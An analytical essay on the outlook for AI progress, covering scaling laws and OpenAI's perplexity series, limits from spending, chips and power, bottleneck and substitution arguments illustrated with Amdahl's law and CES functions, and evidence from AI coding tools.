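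Under the 2022 formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor E. A million times the compute would halve that loss to 0.97 under the 2020 law, but would only reduce it to about 1.72 under the 2022 formula. The part above the floor, however, shrinks faster than total loss does under the 2020 law. If a developer balances model size and data well, that part falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so halving it takes about 90 times the compute, or three years of compute growth at 4.5 times a year. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got a higher floor, 1.82, and steeper exponents, which reduce the compute needed for that halving to about 50 times.

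The often-quoted factor of a million therefore applies to total loss under the older law. Returns diminish under both laws, but halving the error can take a million times as much compute or fifty times as much, depending on whether "error" includes the part that cannot be removed.

### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out these poor returns in early 2025 and called the puzzle the scaling paradox. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was clearly better than the last, but people in most fields would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the 2020 law implies that the compute needed rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as intractable when the resources needed to solve it grow this quickly.

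Better algorithms don't change this relationship if they only reduce the compute needed for training by a constant factor. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a developer who wants to halve the loss still needs a millionfold increase in effective compute, and the method provides only a factor of three.

Part of Ord's answer is that companies started with training runs so small that they could afford to make them many times larger. If a slightly better model earns far more than its predecessor, scaling can be profitable despite poor technical returns.

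The other reply is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in useful ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict, such as those that complete a word or close a bracket. Suppose that 2% of the tokens in a proof require insight, and that a model gives the correct token a probability of 1% in each of these cases. Those tokens add 0.02 × ln(100), or about 0.09, to its average loss. If a better model raises the probability to 90%, they add only 0.002, so the average loss falls by just 0.09 even though the model now usually gets the hard steps right.

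This example shows how the reply could be right, though real improvements are spread over many kinds of token, and a model can also lower its loss by learning trivia. Ord is right about loss per dollar. Whether ability per dollar has also got worse depends on how ability is measured, and that is hard to settle because there is no agreed scale.

### What a speed-up would take

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year and the 2020 law holds, the loss after t years is

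L(t) = L(0) · g^(−0.05·t)

Exponential growth in compute alone reduces loss by a steady percentage each year, so the yearly fall gets smaller in absolute terms. Progress speeds up only if g rises, the exponent improves, or people measure progress by something that responds more than proportionally to loss.

To double the yearly rate of decline (measured in logarithms), a company must square its growth factor g, from 4.5 times a year to about 20.

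Raising the exponent to 0.1 would reduce the millionfold increase to about a thousandfold. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim the first theory that predicts the exponents for a modern language model when data is the limit. If the exponents do follow from the statistics of the text, they may be hard to change without changing the data. But Ord points out that people become intelligent without reading the entire internet, so methods that scale much better are at least possible.

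The choice of measure matters most for the record so far. If every 5% cut in loss doubled the time horizon, a 7.2% yearly fall in loss would double the horizon about every eight months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. The horizon would grow exponentially while the loss fell slowly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models the best attainable benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of pretraining compute. When compute grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so scores rise faster each year until they reach the steepest part of the curve, then more slowly. Both patterns could occur without any change in the underlying trend.

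Loss also leaves out a good deal of progress. It measures *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning training comes later and can greatly improve a model without lowering its loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to separate the effects of these two stages using open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models are similar, which Ivanov doesn't assume, pretraining scaling laws cover only about half of recent progress.

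### OpenAI's perplexity series

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, so outsiders have had little chance to check scaling laws against leading models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's results from GPT-3.5 onward for *base models*, meaning models after pretraining only.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so the log-perplexity that OpenAI reports is the loss itself. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in the dataset, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results.

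| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

These figures support the reply to Ord. The typical probability (a geometric mean) rose by only ten percentage points between the model behind the first ChatGPT and one that, by Pachocki's account, produced groundbreaking mathematics. But part of that gain came from reasoning training, and Zvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the timing doesn't show lower perplexity caused the jump. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

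More surprisingly, log-perplexity began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of the 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The data come from OpenAI's own code, which the company had held back from training.

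Neither period seems to fit the 2020 law. A fall of 0.022 from about 0.9 is 2.4% a year, only a third of the fall expected under the law when compute grows 4.5 times a year. A fall of 0.156 from about 0.8 is nearly 20% a year, which under the law would require effective compute to grow nearly eightyfold a year. These comparisons are rough because the law's exponent came from web text, and the exponent for code may well be different.

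Averaged over a longer period, the fall looks much more ordinary. If GPT-4's loss had fallen by 7.2% a year from March 2023, it would have reached 0.76 around August 2025. OpenAI did not reach that level until 2026, so the steep fall may have been the company catching up after a long stall. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for this reading. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, which left enough time for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months.

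OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a footnote to Pachocki's post attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. If the steep decline reflects catching up, the slope should soon flatten, whereas Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could begin as soon as 2027. Less than a year of steep decline is too little evidence to choose between these views.

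The way the losses were measured may explain some of the curve's shape. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in 2024, and Zvi reports a concern that the series doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some progress after GPT-4, though it could hardly explain a steep fall in 2026. Ord suspects the shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether the scaling law had changed or OpenAI had just used more compute.

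Figures from other companies don't settle the question yet. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Jared Kaplan, who helped formulate the 2020 law and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, published the company's declining loss curve in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) argues that loss can be unsuitable even for choosing between two models.

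The series does show whether the returns from pretraining were "mostly dead", a question Redwood Research raised in May 2025, when the largest models seemed disappointing for their size. OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly. The ECI frontier kept rising during the stall, so overall progress continued even though the loss hardly moved.

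### Money, chips and power

Growth in compute depends heavily on spending. Redwood Research forecasts that compute will grow 3.5 times a year, a figure it gets by multiplying growth in spending (2.6 times) by growth in the computation a dollar buys (1.35 times). Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 4 times a year over the past decade. Past growth was faster partly because companies made training runs longer, and they can't keep extending them.

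By Redwood Research's figures, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in computation, measured on a logarithmic scale. A company that spent $1 billion on a training run and multiplied its spending by 2.6 every year would spend about $119 billion after five years and $800 billion after seven. Very few organisations could afford that unless their models had already earned the money. If spending stopped growing, computation would grow only as it became cheaper, and halving the loss under the 2020 law would take 46 years instead of 11.

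Chip production is another limit. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that about 15% of the world's chip-making capacity went into AI chips. At that share, AI chip production could double fewer than three times before it used all existing capacity, and further growth would then require new factories. Redwood Research expected limits on investment or factories to slow compute growth by around 2029, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later.

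Electricity also gets harder to supply as the sites grow. A one-gigawatt data centre needs about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Doubling its capacity takes a second reactor's worth of power, and doubling it again takes two more. Genewein and colleagues think investment in energy and gigawatt sites makes it credible that the trend will last until the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute a thousandfold. They consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

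Companies may also hold back by choice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and criticizes the lack of any way for outsiders to verify the delay. At 4.5 times a year, compute grows by about 19% in six weeks. One such delay shifts the growth curve slightly later, whereas a lower growth rate leaves compute further behind its previous trend each year.

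### Forecasts of a slowdown

Some forecasters expect AI progress to slow before growth in compute does. Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that horizon growth will drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. While that share was small, companies could multiply it without increasing their total compute. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and Redwood Research estimated that existing compute left room for about 30 times more than o3 used. That allows about one and a half more tenfold increases, after which compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute.

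Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon measure. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. From this model and the fact that compute and horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth.

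If the horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows 4.5-fold a year, each doubling of the horizon goes with about 2.4 times the compute. At that ratio, the horizon would double only every 15 months if compute growth fell to 2-fold a year. Using OpenAI's compute projection, Whitfill and colleagues find that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than under a simple extrapolation.

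That delay depends on algorithmic progress slowing along with compute growth. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect, because companies short of compute would invest more in algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues allow for little of this offset, and their assumptions also rule out AI software continuing to speed up its own development without more hardware. They call their experimental support limited.

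The premise of constant growth is also weaker than it was. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but long-run estimates of compute growth show no matching rise, so the two have not grown in strict proportion over the last couple of years. If the faster growth came from expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, proportionality could return once that expansion ends. A slowdown in compute growth would then slow horizon growth about as much as Whitfill and colleagues predict.

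## Whether progress needs many things to improve at once

A slowdown in computing power matters a lot unless better methods or data can replace the missing compute. Writers on both sides often describe AI progress as *diffuse*, meaning it comes from many small gains across many inputs or skills. That description can mean two different things, with opposite implications.

The many-sources claim is that progress is the sum of small contributions from better chips, cleaner data, faster code and hundreds of other improvements. Suppose there are 100 equal, independent sources, and each one's contribution typically varies by 50% from year to year. The total would vary by only about 5%, because the ups and downs mostly cancel out, so progress would be smooth. It would also be hard to stop, since 99% of it would continue if one source stopped contributing.

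The other is the weakest-link claim, that the whole can't improve faster than its slowest part because the parts are useful only in combination. Suppose a better system needs ten components, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready this year. The chance that all ten will be ready is 35%. With 100 components, the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

Having more parts therefore makes progress steadier if their contributions add up, but slower if all of them have to be in place. A breakthrough that makes one of 100 equal sources ten times as productive raises the sum by 9%, while making one of 100 necessary components ten times as good has no effect unless that component was holding back the rest. Evidence on one claim doesn't settle the other. For example, two innovations account for most measured efficiency gains, which counts against many small sources but is compatible with progress being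 limited by its weakest component.

### The horsepower comparison

Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, interviewed two defenders of the weakest-link claim in 2025. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu objected to the term "intelligence explosion", which refers to a runaway rise in capability once AI can improve itself. He compared it to "calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

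1. The Industrial Revolution consisted of many changes at about the same time, in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as in engines.
2. These changes were complementary, so each was worth much less without the others.
3. Intelligence will be to the AI transition what horsepower was to the industrial one: one necessary input among several.
4. The other inputs, such as experiments, supply chains and customer demand, will improve much more slowly than intelligence.
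5. Therefore a rapid rise in intelligence alone will not bring a comparably rapid rise in technology or output.

Besiroglu and Erdil expect explosive economic growth eventually, though Erdil estimated that AI won't be able to do everything a remote worker does until around 2045. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises an essay in which Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of the growth will come from AI doing ordinary jobs rather than research.

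### Testing the premises

Historians broadly support premise 1, that many things changed together. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (Ramani and Wang, The Gradient, 2023) cites Kenneth Pomeranz on the luck of coal deposits and convenient geography, and Jürgen Osterhammel on mobility, empires and networks.

But the steam era can't show what happens when one input improves much faster than the others, because engines improved slowly. According to *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026), Thomas Newcomen's steam engines of about 1750 turned 0.5% of their fuel's energy into useful work, compared with 2% for James Watt's in 1800, 10% for steam engines by 1850 and 20% by 1900. That fortyfold gain over 150 years, or about 2.5% a year, was slow enough for farms, canals and banks to change alongside, whereas AI might improve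 tenfold in a few years.

Premise 2, that these changes needed each other, doesn't follow from their happening together, and there are examples for and against it. Watt promoted his engines in horsepower, which told customers how many horses an engine could replace. Engines substituted for horses but complemented coal, so each improvement made the mines more valuable. Ramani and Wang mention the economist Robert Fogel's finding that railways added little to growth because canals and roads were nearly as good. They use it to warn against hype, but it also suggests that an economy can manage without something that looks essential. *Explosive growth from substitution* presents the Industrial Revolution itself as a case of growth through replacing labour.

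Erdil grants that some inputs are replaceable. An aircraft maker short of aluminium can use a worse metal and burn more fuel, whereas an excellent general with only 100 soldiers can't achieve much. So premise 2 is too general, but the argument can still hold because it needs only one essential input without a good substitute.

The history of AI gives some support to premise 3, that intelligence is one necessary input among several. Besiroglu told Patel that reasoning training looks easy now but would have seemed insurmountable in 2015, before developers had tens of thousands of chips, trillions of tokens of text and ways to run large models quickly. Patel was more struck by how little extra training reasoning required once these were in place. Both observations fit the weakest-link claim, but they also show that it doesn't always imply slow progress, because a technology that lacks one part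 can stall for years and then advance quickly when the part arrives.

The two men also apply the premise to skills. Erdil points out that booking flights is a small fraction of a travel agent's job, so automating it automates little of the job. Besiroglu counts about one major new ability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, for every thousandfold increase in compute. He thought the world could afford only another three or four tenfold increases before data centres took up a sizable share of its output, enough for perhaps one more ability at that rate. He listed coherence over very long tasks among the missing abilities.

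That count now looks too pessimistic, at least for software. About a year after the interview, the longest horizon on METR's chart had risen from under two hours to at least 16, while compute for leading models had probably grown less than tenfold. But Besiroglu had asked for more than software ability. His example of a convincing feat was a model finishing a newly released computer game it had never seen.

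Patel objects mainly to premise 4, that the other inputs will lag behind. He imagines many AI researchers working in parallel on software libraries, chip-level code, training tasks and optimisation methods. Each improvement would make models cheaper to run and train, which would allow more AI researchers and experiments. Patel is therefore using the claim that progress has many sources as an argument for acceleration. Besiroglu replies that experiments need hardware, and that important innovations tend to come from companies with plenty of chips. When Patel points out that OpenAI once overtook Google DeepMind with far less compute, Erdil answers that poor management can be a bottleneck too.

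Erdil's answer is correct, but it makes the theory harder to test because either outcome would fit it. Compute is slow to expand over months, but over several years AI might speed up the slow inputs too, and the argument doesn't include an estimate of how fast.

### The complexity brake

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained language models, argues for premise 4 in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He says that AI already helps to build better AI, but that friction will keep this from becoming a runaway process. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

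As models become more complex, improvements that were once independent can start to depend on each other. A team with a simple model can keep almost any change that helps, but in a leading model, a change that improves mathematics may make the writing worse. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as loss, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together.

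Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, describes a small synthetic dataset from his own work that was meant to teach a model to follow instructions but also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find rather than something a program could have reached by steadily raising a score.

A reader replied in the comments that *AI 2027*, the fast scenario Lambert was criticising, assumes AI will eventually do the whole job better than the best people, including the messy data work, so it doesn't depend on routine optimisation being enough. If that happens, the friction Lambert describes would slow progress but not stop it. The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't say how long the delay would last, and the reader himself considers the scenario's timetable aggressive.

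Allen's evidence for the brake is weak. He cites a study that found patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, but patent counts don't measure the patents' value. AI systems have added tools, memory and reasoning since 2024, and the ECI frontier kept up its faster pace until at least mid-2026. Lambert's forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential matches the ECI but not the time horizon.

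### Amdahl's law

Lambert also doubts that a company can make good use of thousands of AI agents at once. To illustrate this he uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does eight hours of a ten-hour job ten times as fast, those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes. The other two hours are unchanged, so the whole job takes 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, those two hours would remain, so the job could never go more than five times as fast.

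| Share of work sped up | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI covers 80% of the work, making AI ten times faster again raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 times to only 4.8 times. Extending the original tenfold speed-up to 95% of the work instead raises it to 6.9 times. A bottleneck argument therefore needs an estimate of the share that AI can't speed up, since there will always be some bottleneck, even in work that goes 50 times as fast.

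In Lambert's example, a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40. Few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. If each task takes 15 minutes to specify and check, 32 tasks fill an eight-hour day, whether the company has 40 agents or 10,000. But that time may fall, because AI can also help specify and check tasks.

### How readily one input replaces another

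Amdahl's law assumes that nobody can skip or replace the slow work. Economists use a more general formula, the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function, in which the scope for replacement can vary. For two inputs X and Z, output is

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the weight on X, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. More exactly, it is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The table starts with equal weights and one unit of each input, then increases only X.

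| Elasticity | Output when X rises tenfold | Output when X rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | no limit |

The weakest-link claim is the top row of this table and the many-sources claim is the bottom row. Most real cases lie between them. The scarce input sets a ceiling on output only when the elasticity is below 1.

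Ramani and Wang, in The Gradient, describe an economy that only writes essays and constructs buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast, the economy may only double, because essays can't replace buildings. The CES formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 gives that result. They apply the same reasoning to research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids: however fast AI summarises, someone still has to pipette before the next paper. They also quote the economist Matt Clancy, who concludes that if some of invention can't be automated, there is no acceleration at all. His conclusion is stricter than their own example, where output still doubles on the way to its ceiling.

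Elasticities are hard to measure because the cases in the table look alike when inputs change only a little. If X rises by 10%, output rises by 4.5% at an elasticity of 0.25 and by 5% with perfect substitutes. If X rises tenfold, output rises by 26% at an elasticity of 0.25 and by 450% with perfect substitutes. Besiroglu told Patel that the evidence is poor because companies rarely increase one input far ahead of the others. Patel mentioned an informal survey in which AI researchers thought they would still make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of the compute, but Erdil objected that a single researcher with little compute can borrow ideas from others who have plenty.

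*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) estimates that, across the whole economy, AI complements skilled labour combined with equipment but still has a small weight in production.

### Code and releases

Software is a better test, because AI has increased the amount of code far more than anything else in software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, and followed both for 30 weeks.

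Developers bundle changed lines and files into *commits*, propose larger changes for review in *pull requests*, and eventually package a version for users as a *release*. The table gives the increases at each stage 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, supervised agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone on a task.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
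|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

Together, the three kinds of tool raised commits by about 180% but releases by only about 30%. (Autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves.)

Developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and the packaging tool Docker raised them by 23%, so most of the 109% increase for supervised agents is probably real. The result for releases is less certain. Users of Claude Code released 29% more often, but they may simply be more skilled, and the estimates for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's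 own supervised agent were close to zero, with wide margins of error.

To estimate the elasticity, the researchers modelled each stage as a CES function of the previous stage's output and human effort. An elasticity of 0.25 fitted the autocomplete figures best, with a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output. With these values, autocomplete's 228% more code should produce about 9.1% more releases, and an infinite amount of code about 9.5% more. If these estimates are right, autocomplete had already delivered almost all the possible gain from writing code faster, and the larger gain from agents must come from help with the later stages.

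The 0.25 estimate is rough. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to five observations, assumed that every stage works the same way, and held human effort fixed at the later stages. They call the exercise suggestive. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a release with twice as many new features still counts once. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, where much of the gain could be.

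App stores show a further gap between making software and getting people to use it. New iPhone apps rose from at most 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps didn't collect more ratings in total during their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have the time to find and try them. If the problem is time, even perfect AI programmers couldn't remove the bottleneck.

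### A ceiling or a delay

The usual reply is that people reorganise their work around a bottleneck. Programmers who spend less time typing can spend more on review, and companies can hire testers instead of coders. Demirer and colleagues accept that developers will shift their effort, but left this out of their model because including it made the mathematics intractable.

Moving workers to the tasks AI can't do raises the limit on output but doesn't remove it. Suppose again that X and Z have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, and that half the staff do each kind of work. If AI takes over X completely and nobody changes jobs, output can rise by at most 26%. If all the X workers move to Z, they double the scarce input, and output can reach about 2.5 times its old level. Further growth then requires AI to do some of Z as well.

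In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti model that further step. In their model, different tasks complement each other, but machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task. For example, AI may be unable to make up for missing code review by writing more code, but it may still be able to do the review itself. Each time AI takes over a task, the limit moves to the tasks people still do.

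Some of this has already happened in programming. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while supervised agents also prepare material for review and autonomous ones submit whole pull requests. Supervised agents increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicted from their extra code alone. The IMF (2025) notes that a classic debate about past industrial revolutions centres on how long new technology takes to have an effect.

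Three kinds of observation would help to tell a ceiling from a delay:

- **The same tool over a longer period.** If the 20% rise in releases is a ceiling, it should still be near 20% after two years with the same tool. If it is a delay, it should climb towards the 109% rise in commits. The effect on releases did build up gradually over the 30 weeks, but finished code always takes some time to reach users, so this is weak evidence for a long catch-up.
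- **A tool that improves only one stage.** If models get better at writing code but no better at reviewing it, a ceiling implies that releases will hardly change. The sharp rise in Claude Code users' commits after Opus 4.5 doesn't test this, because a better model may help with both.
- **Unfinished work.** Under a delay, the backlog of unreviewed code should grow and then shrink as teams adapt. Under a ceiling, it should keep growing, or developers should abandon more of it.

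Another useful measure would be the human time needed per unit of output. If each release keeps needing the same hours of human judgement, faster models will not help much. If those hours fall with each generation, human judgement is becoming less of a limit, and over a ten-year forecast it may delay progress by a few years. The tasks to watch are those Lambert expects people to keep doing the longest, such as choosing what to try and judging whether it worked. On one such task, designing evaluations, METR saw models improve but not yet produce designs that its staff considered useful.

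## Whether more compute can make up for slow progress elsewhere

A company that is short of good data or new ideas can sometimes get the same improvement by using more computing power. If it always could, the bottleneck argument would lose much of its force, because money can buy compute much faster than it can buy insight. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Data, ideas and individual skills improve slowly and piecemeal.
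2. More compute improves many skills at once, without anyone working on each of them.
3. Compute can replace the slow inputs at a bearable cost.
4. Compute will keep growing quickly.
5. Therefore AI can keep improving quickly even where the other inputs don't.

Premise 4 depends on money, chips and power. Premises 2 and 3 depend on how models learn, and researchers have tested parts of both.

### Why one input might improve many skills

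The best-known explanation for premise 2 comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, such as closing a bracket or adding two-digit numbers. According to the summary in *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), the model learns the most useful pieces first, and how often text requires a piece falls as a power law with the piece's rank in usefulness.

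The scaling law then follows. Suppose text requires the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to n^−α. If ten times the parameters leave room for ten times the skills, the avoidable loss falls by a factor of 10^α. With α at 0.34, the exponent Hoffmann's team found for model size, it falls by 54%.

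On this account, a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps, so new abilities can appear suddenly while the average error falls steadily. The account also explains the poor returns, because the skills a model learns last are the rarest. In the same example, the last skills the bigger model learns are about 22 times as rare as the last ones the smaller model learns, so the bigger model needs about 22 times as much training text for them to appear equally often.

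The theory has had mixed success. Michaud and colleagues confirmed it on toy datasets, and when they sorted a real language model's behaviour into skills, they tentatively found frequencies that roughly matched the observed exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. On Hoffmann's figures, the theory also underestimates the exponent for data, giving α/(1+α), or 0.25, while the team measured 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes a "domino" variant in which the n-th skill takes time proportional to n. This makes the exponents for size and steps equal, which seems closer to published results, but the paper doesn't claim that the variant fully describes scaling.

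Even if the theory is right, it covers only skills that the training data requires. It also predicts that models learn common skills first, so a rare skill comes late however valuable it is. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models how to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. Developers would probably not pay for these environments if larger training runs taught such skills soon enough.

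### Compute in place of data

Companies can use compute to generate training data. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include training BERT, so producing both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone. Distillation therefore saves compute when a company makes a second model, but it does much less for a company that wants to go beyond the best existing model.

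*Synthetic data* is text or worked solutions that a model writes for training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human writing, so for now it extends the supply of human text more than it replaces it. Forethought expects good training data to become harder to produce once models surpass the best people. Until then, companies can filter out bad text or pay experts to demonstrate their work. After that, a model has to produce examples better than any it has seen, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one, which takes a lot of compute. Forethought thinks this will slow progress without stopping it, partly because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. That is plainly true of mathematics and code but less obvious for, say,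 legal strategy.

Developers may also be able to substitute compute for some data curation. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* claims that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best to remove nothing. A large model apparently has enough capacity to learn from the low-quality text without losing what it learns from the rest.

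### Compute in place of human design

That paper's title refers to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In computer chess, for example, brute-force search on special hardware beat programs that relied on chess expertise (Econlib, *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*). Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if the available compute were fixed, when it grows enormously over slightly more than the length of a typical project. If compute for leading models grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, a clever trick that gives a twofold improvement gains less than waiting six months.

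Recent figures for language models fit this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about four-fifths of the two combined. But the study also found that developers' private methods could change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61, so a company that can't afford that much more compute still needs good methods.

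Evidence from older fields is less favourable to Sutton. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas, in which better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace warned that the estimates were probably optimistic. Somebody also has to invent the general methods. The bitter lesson is good advice about which designs will last, but it doesn't show that compute can replace the people who design them. Sutton doesn't endorse every use of compute, either. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake" and want agents to learn from their own experience.

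### Compute in place of training

A company can also leave a model as it is and let it think for longer about each question. Forethought's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes an experiment on competition mathematics in which researchers trained a small model with up to about 24,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. With standard training, the model's score levelled off at about 30% once its reasoning reached that length. With another method, the model worked in chunks and kept only the end of its notes after each chunk. Its score continued to rise well past the training limit and was about 35% at 128,000 tokens.

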